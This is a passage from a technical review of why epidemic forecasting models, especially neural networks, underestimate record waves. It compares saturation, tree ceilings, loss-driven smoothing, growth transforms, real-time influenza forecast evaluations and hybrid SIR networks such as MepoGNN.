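GELU networks of other sizes behaved the same way in 14 of 15 cases. The GELU network was the most accurate of the three up to x = 6, because two straight lines approximate a parabola tolerably well over a short distance. The sigmoid result is the most useful for epidemics. A network made entirely of saturating units rose to more than twice its training maximum of 9 before it flattened.

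Rocha and colleagues limit their account to networks with few inputs and no normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal values within bounds. They cite earlier work by Kang and colleagues, who found that when inputs are very unusual, large networks often fall back to a constant close to the best single guess for all the training data. For an epidemic forecaster, that would be something like an average week, which is a much worse forecast in a surge than a straight line. Transformers usually have normalisation layers, including the one that Fitra and colleagues tested, so the straight-line result may not hold for a transformer in a record wave.

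### Decision trees as a contrast

Decision trees truly cannot extrapolate. A tree sorts each input into a leaf through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "were there more than 4,000 cases last week?", and forecasts the average outcome of the training examples in that leaf. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so if no training outcome was above 6,000, no forecast will be, and a window at 12,000 cases ends in the same leaf as one at 6,000. A random forest averages many trees, so it has the same limit. Boosted trees add up many small corrections and can forecast slightly above the training maximum, but their forecasts still stop changing once the inputs leave the training range.

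Khalil, Al Handawi and colleagues (2022) compared six models in *Weekly Nowcasting of New COVID-19 Cases Using Past Viral Load Measurements*, testing them on Lebanon's cases from December 2020 to March 2021, which they had kept out of training. Each model forecast the average daily count for the coming week. Converted back into cases, the typical error was about 720 a day for boosted trees, 450 for a sequence-to-sequence LSTM, 300 for a feedforward network and 240 for a linear regression. The boosted trees had fitted their training data almost perfectly. A ceiling on their forecasts would produce this pattern, but Khalil and colleagues do not attribute it to one. The trees also did worst in an earlier test period, so memorising the training data probably explains part of the result.

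A tree model can also have low average error and still miss the peak. *Machine learning forecasts for seasonal epidemic peaks* compared models for respiratory syncytial virus. Random forests had the lowest day-to-day errors, but a linear model gave the best forecasts of the timing and height of the 2019–20 winter peak.

### The pull toward ordinary values

The training loss is also an average, which pulls forecasts down even where no ceiling exists. Lueangwitchajaroen, Anupong and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging universal and transfer learning models for influenza prediction in Thailand*, trained ReLU networks to forecast next month's influenza incidence. They used 100 months of data from 22 provinces (2,200 examples) and tested on the last 17 months. The forecasts followed influenza's rise and fall but were too low at the peaks in provinces with high incidence, such as Bangkok, Chiang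 Mai and Rayong.

The networks also underestimated those peaks in the training data, so extrapolation cannot be the whole cause. Lueangwitchajaroen and colleagues suggest that a network trained to minimise average error smooths its forecasts and pulls extremes toward the mean, because months of low or moderate incidence vastly outnumber extreme ones. They did not test this by changing the loss. Retraining the network separately for each of 54 further provinces raised the correlation between forecast and actual incidence from 0.37 to 0.71 in the test period, but forecasts of the highest values were still too low. Correlation is a poor measure of this error, because a forecast that is always half the true value has a correlation of 1.

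Similar windows can also have different futures, which adds to the problem of rarity. Suppose four earlier windows ended with 5,000 cases a day and rising, and two weeks later the counts were 4,000, 4,000, 4,000 and 10,000. A network that cannot distinguish the four windows has to give the same forecast for all of them. The forecast with the lowest squared error is the mean of the later counts, 5,500. The forecast with the lowest absolute error, the loss that Cao and colleagues used, is the median, 4,000. For the wave that reached 10,000, these forecasts are 45% and 60% too low. A larger network trained on the same windows would do no better. Only a forecast with a range, or an input that distinguishes the fourth window from the rest, could show that a larger wave was possible.

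Results from the river networks suggest that the averaged loss may also set the ceiling. The Swiss training data contained 66 days with flows above 73 mm, about 0.01% of the total. The smallest network trained on each of them 20 times, yet its ceiling was still 73 mm. The LSTM's design allowed larger weights. Baste and colleagues suspect that fitting the floods would have made the network less accurate on ordinary days. They also name the squared-error loss as a possible cause, though they could not separate the two. Other loss functions helped only to some extent. In earlier work, giving more weight to high flows improved forecasts of flood peaks but made forecasts worse overall, a trade-off that a hospital planner might accept.

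### A turning point at the old peak

A network can also forecast too few cases because it has learned that waves end at a certain height. Suppose every earlier wave peaked near 6,000 cases a day. Then every training window that ended near 6,000 came just before a fall. Immunity, restrictions or warmer weather may have caused these falls, but a network that takes in only case counts has no data on them. The training loss cannot distinguish the rule that cases fall when growth stops from the rule that cases fall when they reach 6,000, because both give the same forecasts for every wave on record.

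A new wave has grown 40% in the past week, from 4,286 to 6,000 cases a day. If it keeps growing at that rate, daily cases will reach 8,400 next week and 11,760 the week after. The network's forecast depends on the rule it learned in training.

| Learned rule | Next week | Week after | How far too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves stop rising at 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 29% and 49% |
| Continue the straight line through the last two values | 7,714 | 9,429 | 8% and 20% |
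| Multiply the last value by 1.4 | 8,400 | 11,760 | exact |

A network that expected cases to fall after 6,000, as they had before, would have a larger error than the first row. The straight line does reasonably well at first, but its fourth-week forecast is 12,857 against a true 23,050, or 44% too low. The third rule is no more complicated, since it is a single multiplication that a network with an ordinary linear output can carry out at any scale. But its forecasts never level off or fall, so it would overshoot as soon as growth slowed, as Redman and Mullany's model did in 2025.

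Varied training data could distinguish between the two rules about when waves end. If earlier waves had peaked at 1,500, 4,000 and 6,000, the rule "fall at 6,000" would have failed on the first two, and training would have pushed the network to treat slowing growth as the signal that a wave is ending. Training on several records of very different sizes might have the same effect. Dividing each window by its latest count would remove the level from the input, which is one reason to forecast growth.

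It is hard to prove from forecasts alone that a real network has learned a turning point, but the low forecasts that Murayama and colleagues saw in Okayama's large influenza season are what one would expect if it had. *Predicting influenza in the post-COVID era* reports similar results for monthly influenza cases in Ontario. It covers an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) and a transformer, all trained on January 2014 to July 2017 and tested on August 2022 to November 2025. All three forecast the later peaks too low, although the LSTM and GRU got the timing and general seasonal shape right. Their R² values were only between 0.04 and 0.13. A transformer does not have an LSTM's ceiling, so saturation alone is unlikely to have caused all three failures. All three were also trained on the same 43 months, which include only three complete winters, so they had hardly any way to learn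 whether peaks must stay near their typical height.

*Development of an Early Alert System for an Additional Wave* detects new COVID-19 waves by using networks that keep applying the rule they learned in training, even when it no longer holds. The researchers trained LSTMs for South African provinces only on the quiet periods between waves. The networks predicted the daily change in cases from ten inputs, including people's movements and the strictness of restrictions. They did well in the quiet periods and failed when the next wave arrived. The system signalled a probable new wave once the gap between forecast and observed values had stayed above a threshold for at least two days.

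Some authors go further and treat the training maximum as a limit on what a model can forecast. *A model learning framework for inferring the dynamics of transmission rate* (2024) forecasts influenza with a model that learns how transmission responds to outside conditions. One test wave peaked higher than all the training waves, and the paper explains that the model had not learned such high values, which therefore seem "hardly predictable". *Deep Generative Spatiotemporal Engression for Probabilistic Forecasting of Epidemics* claims more broadly that standard sequence models fail to capture sudden surges unless they have special handling for extremes, and gives tuberculosis in Shaanxi, China, as an example.

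A random forest cannot forecast above the highest value in its training data, and neither can a network whose output is capped at that value. Other models can forecast a peak of 12,000 cases without having seen one that high in training. Their forecasts depend on whether the rule they learned uses the number of cases or the growth in cases.

Some evidence suggests that networks can learn the second kind of rule from epidemic data. *Spatio-temporal stochastic graph-based learning for infectious disease forecasting* (2026) describes a network that links neighbouring regions and detected upward trends in both small and large waves. When cases fluctuated, it predicted the relative change one step late. It also sometimes forecast peaks that were too high, which a model limited to past values would be unlikely to do. But the spring and summer wave of 2022, one of the test waves, had a small peak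 similar to those in the training data. The result therefore supports a rule that works at different sizes within the range of earlier waves, but does not show whether the same network could have forecast a wave beyond that range.

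## Forecasting growth instead of case counts

A network can forecast above an old record if it has learned from the growth of cases, and rescaling the counts before training encourages this. Suppose a region reports 3,000, 4,200 and 5,880 cases in three successive weeks, and no earlier wave there passed 2,000 a week. Dividing each count by the last one gives 0.51, 0.71 and 1.00. An old wave of 300, 420 and 588 gives the same three numbers, so a network that learned to output 1.4 for the old wave will output 1.4 again. Multiplying by 5,880 gives a forecast of 8,232 cases, more than four times the old record, although the network's input and output both stayed within the training range. The division also prevents the network from learning that waves peak at a particular case count.

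### Transforms and differences

A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so a wave growing 40% a week rises by 0.336 a week on the natural-log scale, whether it stands at 588 cases or 5,880. Exponential growth in cases is therefore a straight line on that scale. Logs narrow the gap between a record wave and earlier ones but don't close it. The log of 8,232 is 9.0, against 7.6 for the old record of 2,000, and a random forest trained on logs still couldn't predict anything above 7.6.

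Differencing deals with that gap by having the model forecast the change from the latest value. The modeller then adds the latest value back. A difference between two logs is the log of the growth factor, so a doubling of cases gives the same difference in a small wave as in a large one.

Logs exaggerate changes in very small counts, so some teams prefer milder transforms from the Box–Cox family, (x^λ − 1)/λ. Setting λ = 1 only subtracts 1 from each count, λ = 0.5 amounts to a square root, and λ = 0.25 amounts to a fourth root. The formula approaches the logarithm as λ approaches 0. The table shows the output a network needs for next week if cases grow by 40%.

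| What the network forecasts | From 588 cases | From 5,880 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 823 | 8,232 |
| Change in count | 235 | 2,352 |
| Change in fourth root | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Change in logarithm | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| Count divided by last value | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The fourth root removes only part of the effect of size. A step of 0.43 means 40% growth at 588 cases but only 21% at 5,880. If 0.43 was the largest step in the training data, a model that cannot extrapolate would forecast about 7,130 cases, which is well above the old record but 13% too low.

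### Reversible instance normalization

Many recent transformers rescale every window by its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. Kim and colleagues introduced this method in 2021 as reversible instance normalization, or RevIN, where an "instance" is a single window:

x′ = (x − μ)/σ,  y = σ·y′ + μ

The network maps the rescaled window x′ to y′, and the second formula converts y′ into cases. Both steps use the μ and σ of the input window, because nobody knows the future ones. The original method also has a learned scale and shift, which some transformers leave out.

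In the example, μ is 4,360 and σ is 1,181. The window becomes −1.15, −0.14 and 1.29, and the network has to output 3.28 to forecast 8,232 cases. The wave ten times smaller gives the same normalized values.

RevIN also removes most of the information about the growth rate from the input. A window growing 10% a week becomes −1.20, −0.04 and 1.24, which is hard to tell from the window growing 40%, especially with noisy counts. A straight-line rise gives identical inputs whatever its slope. The formula restores the slope through σ when it converts the output into cases, so RevIN suits a network that continues straight lines. To continue exponential growth, a network has to infer the growth rate from the window's slight curvature. In a quiet period, σ is small, so dividing by it stretches random noise to the same range as a real wave.

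The choice of centre also affects the forecast. If the modeller subtracts the window's mean, a network output of zero gives a forecast of 4,360 cases, well below the latest count. If the modeller subtracts the last value instead, an output of zero gives the persistence forecast, which repeats the latest count of 5,880.

### What rescaling costs

Dividing a window of case counts by its last value removes information about how many people can still catch the disease. Suppose two cities each have a million people, official counts include every infection, and each case infects 1.4 others about a week later. If nobody was immune at the start, weekly cases stop growing once 29% of a city has caught the disease. One city reports 3,000, 4,200 and 5,880 cases in its first three weeks, and the other reports ten times as many. Three more weeks of 40% growth would bring their totals to about 49,000 and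 490,000. The first total is plausible, but in the second city weekly cases would stop growing when the total reached about 290,000. The two windows are identical after division, so the network has to give both cities the same growth forecast.

Case counts are a poor guide to immunity because they depend on testing and leave out earlier waves. Their level still carries some information, and a modeller can supply it as a separate input while forecasting only the change.

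Converting a growth forecast back to counts also makes its errors multiplicative. If a model forecasts 50% weekly growth when the true figure is 40%, then four weeks after 5,880 cases it forecasts 29,768 against a true 22,589, which is 32% or about 7,200 cases too high. In the wave ten times smaller, the same growth error makes the forecast about 720 cases too high. A loss function on the log scale treats the two misses as equal, although the larger one would matter more to a hospital.

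The log scale can also pull forecasts down. In the earlier example of four similar windows, three of the later counts were 4,000 and one was 10,000. Minimising squared error on the logs gives a forecast of about 5,030 instead of 5,500, because logs reduce the influence of the one large wave.

Forecasting growth also lets forecast ranges widen as cases rise. A range from half to double the central forecast is 1,500 cases wide when that forecast is 1,000 and 15,000 wide when it is 10,000. In a record wave, a range with a fixed width in cases would soon be too narrow.

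### Comparing transforms inside transformers

In the University of Georgia dissertation *Statistical Transformations and Normalization Strategies in Transformer Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Rana (2025) tested these choices on three transformers that already normalized each window. PatchTST splits the window into short segments, iTransformer treats each variable's whole history as one unit, and TimeXer adds outside variables to a segmented series. The data were weekly US counts of influenza-like illness, COVID-19 deaths and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) detections.

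Rana compared the usual scaling by the training mean and standard deviation with the same scaling after a transform. The two scores were the average error in counts and a symmetric percentage error, which divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the outcome. The table shows how the logarithm changed each error, averaged over horizons. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Data and measure | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeXer |
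|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza-like illness, percentage error | −39% | −30% | −12% |
| Influenza-like illness, error in counts | −20% | −13% | −2% |
| COVID-19 deaths, percentage error | +6% | +23% | −6% |
| COVID-19 deaths, error in counts | +2% | +43% | −4% |
| RSV, percentage error | −39% | −44% | −36% |
| RSV, error in counts | +14% | −4% | +11% |

The influenza data come closest to a surge test because counts were higher in the test period than in the training period. With ordinary scaling, PatchTST followed the general pattern but forecast the peaks too low. A log transform brought its forecasts closer to the actual peaks, so normalizing each window was not enough by itself. Some of the rise in counts may reflect more clinics reporting. Every version failed when COVID-19 arrived in early 2020.

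The RSV results show the drawback of treating errors as multiplicative. Training on logs cut percentage errors by more than a third, largely because it gave quiet weeks more weight, but two of the three networks made larger errors in counts. For COVID-19 deaths, the log scale spread the first few weeks, with 1, 15 and 42 deaths, over a wide range. It reduced the difference between 10,000 and 20,000 deaths to 0.69, less than the difference between 15 and 42.

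A square root worked better on the COVID-19 data for two networks, cutting PatchTST's error in forecasting deaths by 12% and TimeXer's by 17%, but it raised iTransformer's by 23%. Adding differencing to the log gave no consistent gain. These results contradict Rana's conclusion that every transform beat ordinary scaling across all models. The best Box–Cox λ was 0.19 for influenza-like illness, 0.47 for COVID-19 deaths and about zero for RSV, so the right transform seems to depend on the disease and the length of the record.

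Rana also compared ways of centring the window. For influenza forecasts with PatchTST, subtracting the mean gave larger errors in the first weeks, and subtracting the last value gave larger errors later. Rana's method, context-aware instance normalization, adds back the last value for near horizons and the mean for distant ones. It lowered PatchTST's percentage error on influenza forecasts six weeks ahead from 35% to 23%.

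On COVID-19 deaths, the method lowered iTransformer's one-week-ahead percentage error from 27% to 11% but raised its four-week-ahead error from 25% to 33%. The average error in deaths rose by 18%. Rana tried several settings for the switch and reported those with the best average scores, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

### Flusion in the 2023–24 season

UMass-flusion, from the University of Massachusetts, forecast the change in influenza admissions in real time. *Flusion* (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a combination of two boosted-tree models and an autoregression, with no neural network. Trees cannot extrapolate, but these trees forecast a change, and adding that change to the latest value can produce a forecast above any earlier count.

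Ray and colleagues converted admissions to a rate per 100,000 people and took the fourth root. They then divided by the 95th percentile for each place and data source and subtracted the mean. The trees forecast how much this transformed value would change from the latest reported week to the target week. The 114 inputs to the trees included the recent level, slope and curvature, the week of the season and its distance from Christmas.

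The scaling put different data sources on a common scale, so the trees could train on all of them together. The national hospital reporting system had only one ordinary influenza season on record, so Ray and colleagues added two longer records, one from a smaller hospital network and one of visits to outpatient clinics. They also pooled data for states, regions and the whole country. They left out the seasons of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, so the training data contained few examples of extreme waves.

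The season was moderate and within the usual range. In the CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, flusion was the only one of 28 models to beat the CDC's ensemble. The CDC scored forecasts on log-transformed counts, and flusion also won on ordinary counts, with a WIS of 29.6 against 35.5 for the ensemble and 48.5 for persistence. Its 95% intervals contained 97% of outcomes. A baseline that continued the recent trend scored 43.9, so extending growth without learning when it changes gave only about a quarter of flusion's improvement over persistence.

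Ray and colleagues then removed parts of the main tree model, one at a time.

| Version of the main tree model | WIS, 2023–24 |
|---|---|
| Full model | 30.3 |
| Without the fourth root | 31.1 |
| Without inputs that measure the level | 33.9 |
| Trained separately for each state | 37.8 |
| Trained only on national hospital reports | 41.5 |

The fourth root mattered little, and the pooled data mattered most. Ray and colleagues added a version without level inputs to flusion in the eighth week, partly because they suspected that the level might mislead the trees in seasons of unusual size. That version did worse, as one would expect if the level contains useful information in a normal season. But the season was within the usual range, so the result cannot show whether their suspicion was right.

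*A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* (Meyer, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also relied on a longer history, using clinic data to estimate about ten extra seasons of admissions for most states. The rule linking clinic data to admissions, fitted on a log scale, explained only about half the variation in nine states with real hospital records, but the forecasts still finished second among the competing teams. The tuning score divided each model's squared error by that of persistence, which also stops large places and large waves from dominating.

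Flusion failed clearly in one respect even in this ordinary season. Admissions in several northern states peaked near Christmas and again in late February or early March. After the first peak, Flusion, like the CDC's ensemble, typically forecast that admissions would keep falling.

### The larger season that followed

Flusion did not repeat its first place in 2024–25, when peak admissions were about twice the previous year's. Delphi's *season summary 2025*, from the Carnegie Mellon group behind CMU-TimeSeries, ranks PSI-PROF first by WIS, at 128.6, ahead of CMU-TimeSeries at 139.7 and the CDC's ensemble at 140.8. The CDC (2026) still included flusion among its forecasts in late May 2026. However, Ray and colleagues' analysis covers only the moderate season, so flusion's success there is weak evidence of how it would perform in a record wave.

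CMU-TimeSeries is a changing mixture of models. One extends the last four weeks' trend in a straight line, and another uses what earlier seasons did at the same time of year. A third is an autoregression on fourth-root values, trained on the matching weeks of past seasons with the same kinds of extra data as flusion. Where Delphi combined the first two directly, the weight on past seasons rose from 5% at the shortest horizon to 90% at the longest.

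This design limits runaway growth, but Delphi found that its models predicted the downturn far too early, as did the better models from other teams. Errors were about twice as large around the peak as before or after it. The straight-line model was usually close around and after the peak, but its occasional errors were enormous.

Redman and Mullany's dynamic mode decomposition model, which beat CMU-TimeSeries early that season and then overshot the peak, shows why growth forecasts fail this way. The method fits a matrix K to a short recent window so that

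z(t+1) ≈ K·z(t)

where z(t) holds the values of several successive weeks. Applying K repeatedly gives the later weeks, so each pattern in the data grows or shrinks by a constant factor λ every week. If the main factor is 1.4, the forecast three weeks ahead is 2.7 times the latest count. Multiplying every count by ten leaves K unchanged, so the old record has no effect on the forecast, and neither does the number of people still susceptible.

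Redman and Mullany tried to fix the overshoot by adding a memory to their model. The revised model compares the recent dynamics with those of earlier windows and, if it finds a match, forecasts that the same course will follow. It reduced errors at the peak but did worse before the peak because it forecast declines too soon. When they used the memory only in the peak weeks, which they identified afterwards, the national WIS fell by about a tenth, but the model still did not beat persistence.

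The same model looked much better in Canada, where it forecast the share of laboratory tests that were positive. Its national WIS for influenza was 1.50, against 2.73 for persistence, even though it again did badly around the peak. The Canadian hub takes the median of the weekly scores, which a few very bad weeks barely affect, while the American hub takes the mean. The mean is more useful to anyone who needs forecasts mainly for the peak.

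A combination of models did better in the large season. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, scored the CDC's ensemble over three seasons. Its national WIS was 44% below that of persistence in 2024–25, compared with 30% and 26% in the two smaller seasons before it. They also tested ensembles that gave more weight to the models that had scored best in the previous two weeks. One such weighted average forecast more admissions during the climb in January and February 2025, was closer to the actual number, and cut the WIS by a further 20%. But the same method more than doubled the WIS in 2022–23.

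### Exponential forecasts around the peak in England

The UK Health Security Agency forecasts hospital admissions in England 14 days ahead. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, reran the agency's models for every week of that winter. They combined the models in every possible group of three and estimated how much each one helped or hurt the groups that included it. None of the five influenza models was a neural network, but they differed in how they continued a trend:

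- A cubic regression, which fits a smooth curve to recent admissions, gave forecasts that grew or shrank almost exponentially.
- A random walk and an exponential-smoothing model gave roughly flat forecasts.
- A Gaussian process, a flexible statistical curve, drifted back towards a constant average.
- The last model applied the median growth rate that past seasons had shown in the same week of the year.

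The cubic regression hurt the combined forecasts most around the influenza peak, in late December and early January, when the flat models and the Gaussian process did well. This is partly expected, since admissions change little near a peak, and the cubic regression gave reasonable forecasts during the rise and the fall. But forecasters do not know in advance which week is the peak. The agency also paused its forecasts over Christmas, so the results for those weeks come entirely from the reruns, which used corrected data and the models' final settings.

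Using growth rates from past seasons helped, although the model did relatively poorly around the peak, whose date varies from year to year. Over the whole season, the two best combinations of models for influenza both included this one and the random walk. Their 90% prediction intervals nearly always contained the outcome, though Kennedy and colleagues thought the intervals might be too wide.

Forecasting growth directly can also fail when an epidemic is nearly flat. COVID-19 admissions in England barely changed that winter, and around December an experimental model that extrapolated the growth rate with a Gaussian process worsened the score of the groups that included it by up to 50%. Kennedy and colleagues say this model can behave oddly when growth is close to zero. One of the three best groups for COVID-19 included both the random walk and a simpler model that extended a rolling average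 of the growth rate.

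## Neural networks that set transmission rates in an epidemic model

In a hybrid model, the network outputs the rates of an epidemic model, usually the transmission rate β and the removal rate γ, and the SIR equations turn those rates into cases. The hybrid model therefore represents what causes a trend, whereas a growth forecast only extends it. Because the network never has to output a case count, the hybrid model can forecast a record wave from ordinary-looking rates.

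Suppose a region's earlier waves never had more than 15,000 infectious people at once or 3,000 new cases a day, and β stayed between 0.05 and 0.3. A new wave reaches 50,000 infectious people, and the network outputs β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, both values seen in earlier waves. If nearly everyone is still susceptible, the equations give 0.2 × 50,000 = 10,000 new cases for the next day, more than three times the old record. The number of infectious people then grows by 10% a day, which makes it 3.8 times as large after 14 days.

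The equations let the forecast exceed earlier waves, but they also compound any error in the rates. The table shows how the forecast for the same wave changes if the network gets β slightly wrong.

| β from the network | Infectious after 14 days | New cases a day by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (10% too low) | 147,000 | 26,000 |
| 0.20 (correct) | 190,000 | 38,000 |
| 0.22 (10% too high) | 244,000 | 54,000 |

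If β is 10% too high, the number of infectious people is 29% too high after two weeks. New cases are 42% too high, because the equations multiply these two inflated values. The forecasts also depend on an accurate count of infectious people, so a drop in case detection would make them too low, as it did for the Australian models.

### MepoGNN step by step

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built *MepoGNN*, a hybrid of this kind for Japan's 47 prefectures, and later extended it in the paper on the country's fifth wave. MepoGNN's equations are those of a metapopulation SIR model, which tracks the susceptible, infectious and removed people in each region and links the regions through travel.

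For each prefecture, the network takes in 14 days of four series: new confirmed cases, the change in people's movement (from Facebook data), the day of the week, and new cases divided by active cases. Cao and colleagues included this ratio because it reflects the epidemic's trend. It is also close to a direct measurement of β, since new cases are roughly β times the number of infectious people. For a given β, the ratio is the same in small and large waves.

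The model also requires an estimate of travel between prefectures. One version starts with a matrix of commuter numbers from the 2015 census and adjusts it during training. The other uses daily trips derived from the phone locations of several million people. Because travel affects infections with a delay, this version learns how much weight to give each of the past 14 days of trips when it forecasts each of the next 14 days of cases. The largest weight fell on trips 22 days before the day being forecast, close to the three-week delay that a separate study found between nightlife in Tokyo and the reproduction number.

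The network then alternates temporal and graph layers. A temporal layer slides a short filter along each prefecture's series to pick out patterns such as a rise, and a gate like those in an LSTM controls how much of the result passes on. A graph layer mixes each prefecture's values with those of the prefectures it exchanges travellers with, in proportion to the trips in each direction. After several rounds, two final layers output a β and a γ for every prefecture on each of the next 14 days, or 658 values of each.

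The equations do the rest. New cases in prefecture n on the next day are

yₙ(t+1) = βₙ(t+1) · Σₘ ( hₘₙ/Pₘ + hₙₘ/Pₙ ) · Iₘ(t)

Here hₘₙ is the travel from prefecture m to prefecture n, Pₘ is the population of m, and Iₘ is the number of infectious people there. The sum includes n itself. The model adds the new cases to Iₙ, subtracts γₙ·Iₙ for people who recover or die, and repeats the calculation for the next day.

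For example, prefecture A has 10 million residents and prefecture B has 5 million. Each day, 1 million people travel from B to A and 200,000 from A to B. The weight on B's infectious people is 1/5 + 0.2/10 = 0.22. If 10,000 people in B are infectious and A's β is 0.2, they cause 0.2 × 0.22 × 10,000 = 440 new cases a day in A. If half of A's residents make a trip within A each day, the weight on A's own infectious people is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and 50,000 of them cause 10,000 new cases a day, as in the earlier example.

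Cao and colleagues trained the network on reported cases because nobody has measured the true transmission rate, β, of each prefecture on each day. Training compares the final case forecasts with the reported cases and works back through the equations to adjust the network. They began with forecasts one day ahead and added another day after every two passes through the data.

### The test on Japan's fifth wave

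The fifth wave fell in the test period, the last eighth of a 539-day record that ended on 21 September 2021. Cao and colleagues compared two versions of MepoGNN with seven pure neural networks and four versions of the SIR model. Their main measure was the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors the most weight. The table shows RMSE in cases per prefecture per day, taken from their full results.

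| Model | RMSE, 7 days ahead | RMSE, 14 days ahead | Average percentage error, 14 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MepoGNN, daily trips | 160.6 | 253.2 | 62% |
| MepoGNN, commuters | 174.6 | 261.1 | 60% |
| AGCRN (best pure network at 7 days) | 253.1 | 390.4 | 88% |
| DCRNN (best pure network at 14 days) | 323.8 | 377.9 | 70% |
| GraphWaveNet (same main layers as MepoGNN) | 259.9 | 389.8 | 60% |
| SIR with travel, last week's rates | 307.6 | 786.4 | 162% |
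| SIR with travel, fitted rates | 429.8 | 766.1 | 177% |

MepoGNN with daily trips had a 37% lower RMSE than the best pure network seven days ahead and a 33% lower RMSE 14 days ahead. In Tokyo and its three neighbouring prefectures, two of the strongest pure networks could not reproduce the high counts at the wave's peak, while MepoGNN came much closer, as expected from the rate-times-infectious argument.

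GraphWaveNet and MepoGNN had almost the same percentage error, a measure that gives small prefectures as much weight as Tokyo. The equations therefore helped mainly where counts were high. An average error of about 60% two weeks ahead is large for anyone planning hospital beds.

The SIR models could also forecast values above the old record, but at 14 days their errors were about three times MepoGNN's. They kept one set of rates, or repeated last week's, for the whole fortnight. When a wave rises and falls within a few weeks, those rates soon go out of date, and the equations compound the error. MepoGNN did better because its network also forecast how the rates would change.

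Cao and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the model. The figures below are RMSEs averaged over all 14 forecast days.

| Version | Daily trips | Commuters |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 186.1 | 196.2 |
| Without learning the travel matrix | 194.5 | 209.5 |
| Without travel between prefectures in the equations | 200.6 | 203.2 |
| Without the SIR equations | 290.8 | 318.1 |

Without the equations, the error rose by 56% in one version and 62% in the other, to about the level of GraphWaveNet (294.7). The travel data mattered much less, and the differences were within the variation between training runs. When Cao and colleagues replaced the commuter counts with a rough formula based on the populations of two prefectures and the distance between them, the RMSE was 195.6, almost the same as with the census data.

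This is good evidence that the equations help in a surge beyond the training range, but it comes from one surge in one country. Cao and colleagues repeated the training five times with different random starting points, which measures how stable the training is but not how the model would do in another wave. They also did not compare MepoGNN with a persistence baseline.

### A wave that began near zero

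Cao and colleagues also tested MepoGNN on data from Tokyo's sixth wave, when daily cases jumped from near zero to thousands in a very short time. It still did better than the other models they compared, but its forecasts were inaccurate at the start of the wave, which they list as a limitation.

The reason may lie in the case equation. Multiplying by the number infectious lets the model handle case counts higher than those in training, but the wave's speed still depends on β. Suppose β never exceeded 0.3 in training and γ is 0.1. The fastest growth in training was then 20% a day, or 13-fold in two weeks. A wave that doubles every two days grows 128-fold in the same time. If the network kept β at 0.3, its forecast after two weeks would be about a tenth of the true count.

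The starting number of infectious people is also hard to measure when it is small. If tests have found 20 but there are really 60, every later forecast will be a third of the true value, even if the rates are correct.

### Running out of susceptible people

Cao and colleagues left the susceptible term out of MepoGNN's case equation because β would otherwise have to be extremely small. As a result, the equations don't slow the epidemic as people become immune. Cases stop growing only if the network lowers β or raises γ, and its inputs don't include how many people have already been infected or vaccinated.

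Leaving out the susceptible term causes a larger error when the wave reaches more of the population. The earlier example starts with 50,000 infectious people, β = 0.2, γ = 0.1 and nobody immune. After 14 days in a region of 10 million, the equations without the term overestimate the number infectious by only about 4%. In a city of 1 million, they give 190,000 infectious people, while the full SIR model gives 135,000. If the rates stayed the same, their total infections would exceed the city's population by day 26. The omission probably had little effect on two-week forecasts for Japanese prefectures in 2021, but it would matter more for longer forecasts or larger waves.

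Fujita and Akutsu (2025), in *Enhancing epidemic forecasting with a physics-informed spatial identity neural network*, kept the term. Their model, PISID, has about 27,000 trainable parameters and needs only case counts and populations as input. Instead of using graph layers, it learns a short list of numbers for each region that captures how the region differs from the others. It outputs one β and one γ per region for the whole forecast.

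Most hybrids need the number of infectious people as an input, which requires data on recoveries that many countries lack. Fujita and Akutsu calculate this number from case counts. They assume that people stop infecting others once they have tested positive, so each day's reported cases equal γ times the number infectious the day before. If γ is 0.1, then 10,000 reported cases imply 100,000 infectious people the day before.

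PISID passes both rates through a sigmoid, which for β means that each infectious person can cause at most one new infection a day. Real waves rarely come close to that limit, so it would hardly ever matter. A sigmoid on the case count, by contrast, would cap forecasts at the old record.

The accuracy of the susceptible term depends on the count of past infections, and PISID counts only reported cases. Suppose a city of 1 million has had 100,000 reported cases but 400,000 infections. The model starts with 90% of the city susceptible, when the true figure is 60%. The network can compensate by learning a lower β that matches recent growth, but the forecast will still slow down too late, because the model removes only one person from the susceptible group for every four who leave it.

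### Rates that the data cannot pin down

The ambiguity of case counts is a problem for hybrids too. Su and colleagues showed this by putting network-learned rates into an SIRS model, an SIR model in which recovered people gradually lose immunity. The hybrid forecast well from infections alone on simulated epidemics that followed the same equations, but it failed on weekly US data for influenza-like illness, which contain several waves. They explain that seasons, fading immunity and other hidden causes drive those waves, and that the contributions of these causes cannot be separated using infection counts alone. The network can fit the past with the wrong mixture of causes and then forecast the next wave badly.

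Their own model keeps each rate within a range chosen for the disease:

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · b

where b is a network output between 0 and 1. This rules out absurd growth, but it also sets a speed limit. If β_max is 0.3 and γ is 0.1, the model cannot forecast growth faster than 20% a day, even after a variant arrives that spreads at 40%. The modeller therefore has to choose a range wide enough for a variant that doesn't exist yet. Su and colleagues' model beat the alternatives on the influenza data, but it also splits the case series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and noise, so the result does not show how much the bounds helped.

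They also checked the learned rates against simulated epidemics whose true rates were known and changed over time. Given the whole infection series, their model got the direction of change right 67% of the time for β, 51% for the recovery rate, and 41% for the rate of losing immunity, no better than a coin toss. This is a reason to be cautious about interpreting the learned rates.

Cao and colleagues plotted the ratio of β to γ that MepoGNN forecast for Tokyo. It rose after a state of emergency ended, climbed quickly during the Olympics and fell afterwards. This pattern is plausible and shows that the network responded to something real, but a ratio that rises and falls with cases will match many events. The ratio's absolute level means little because the equation leaves out susceptible people.

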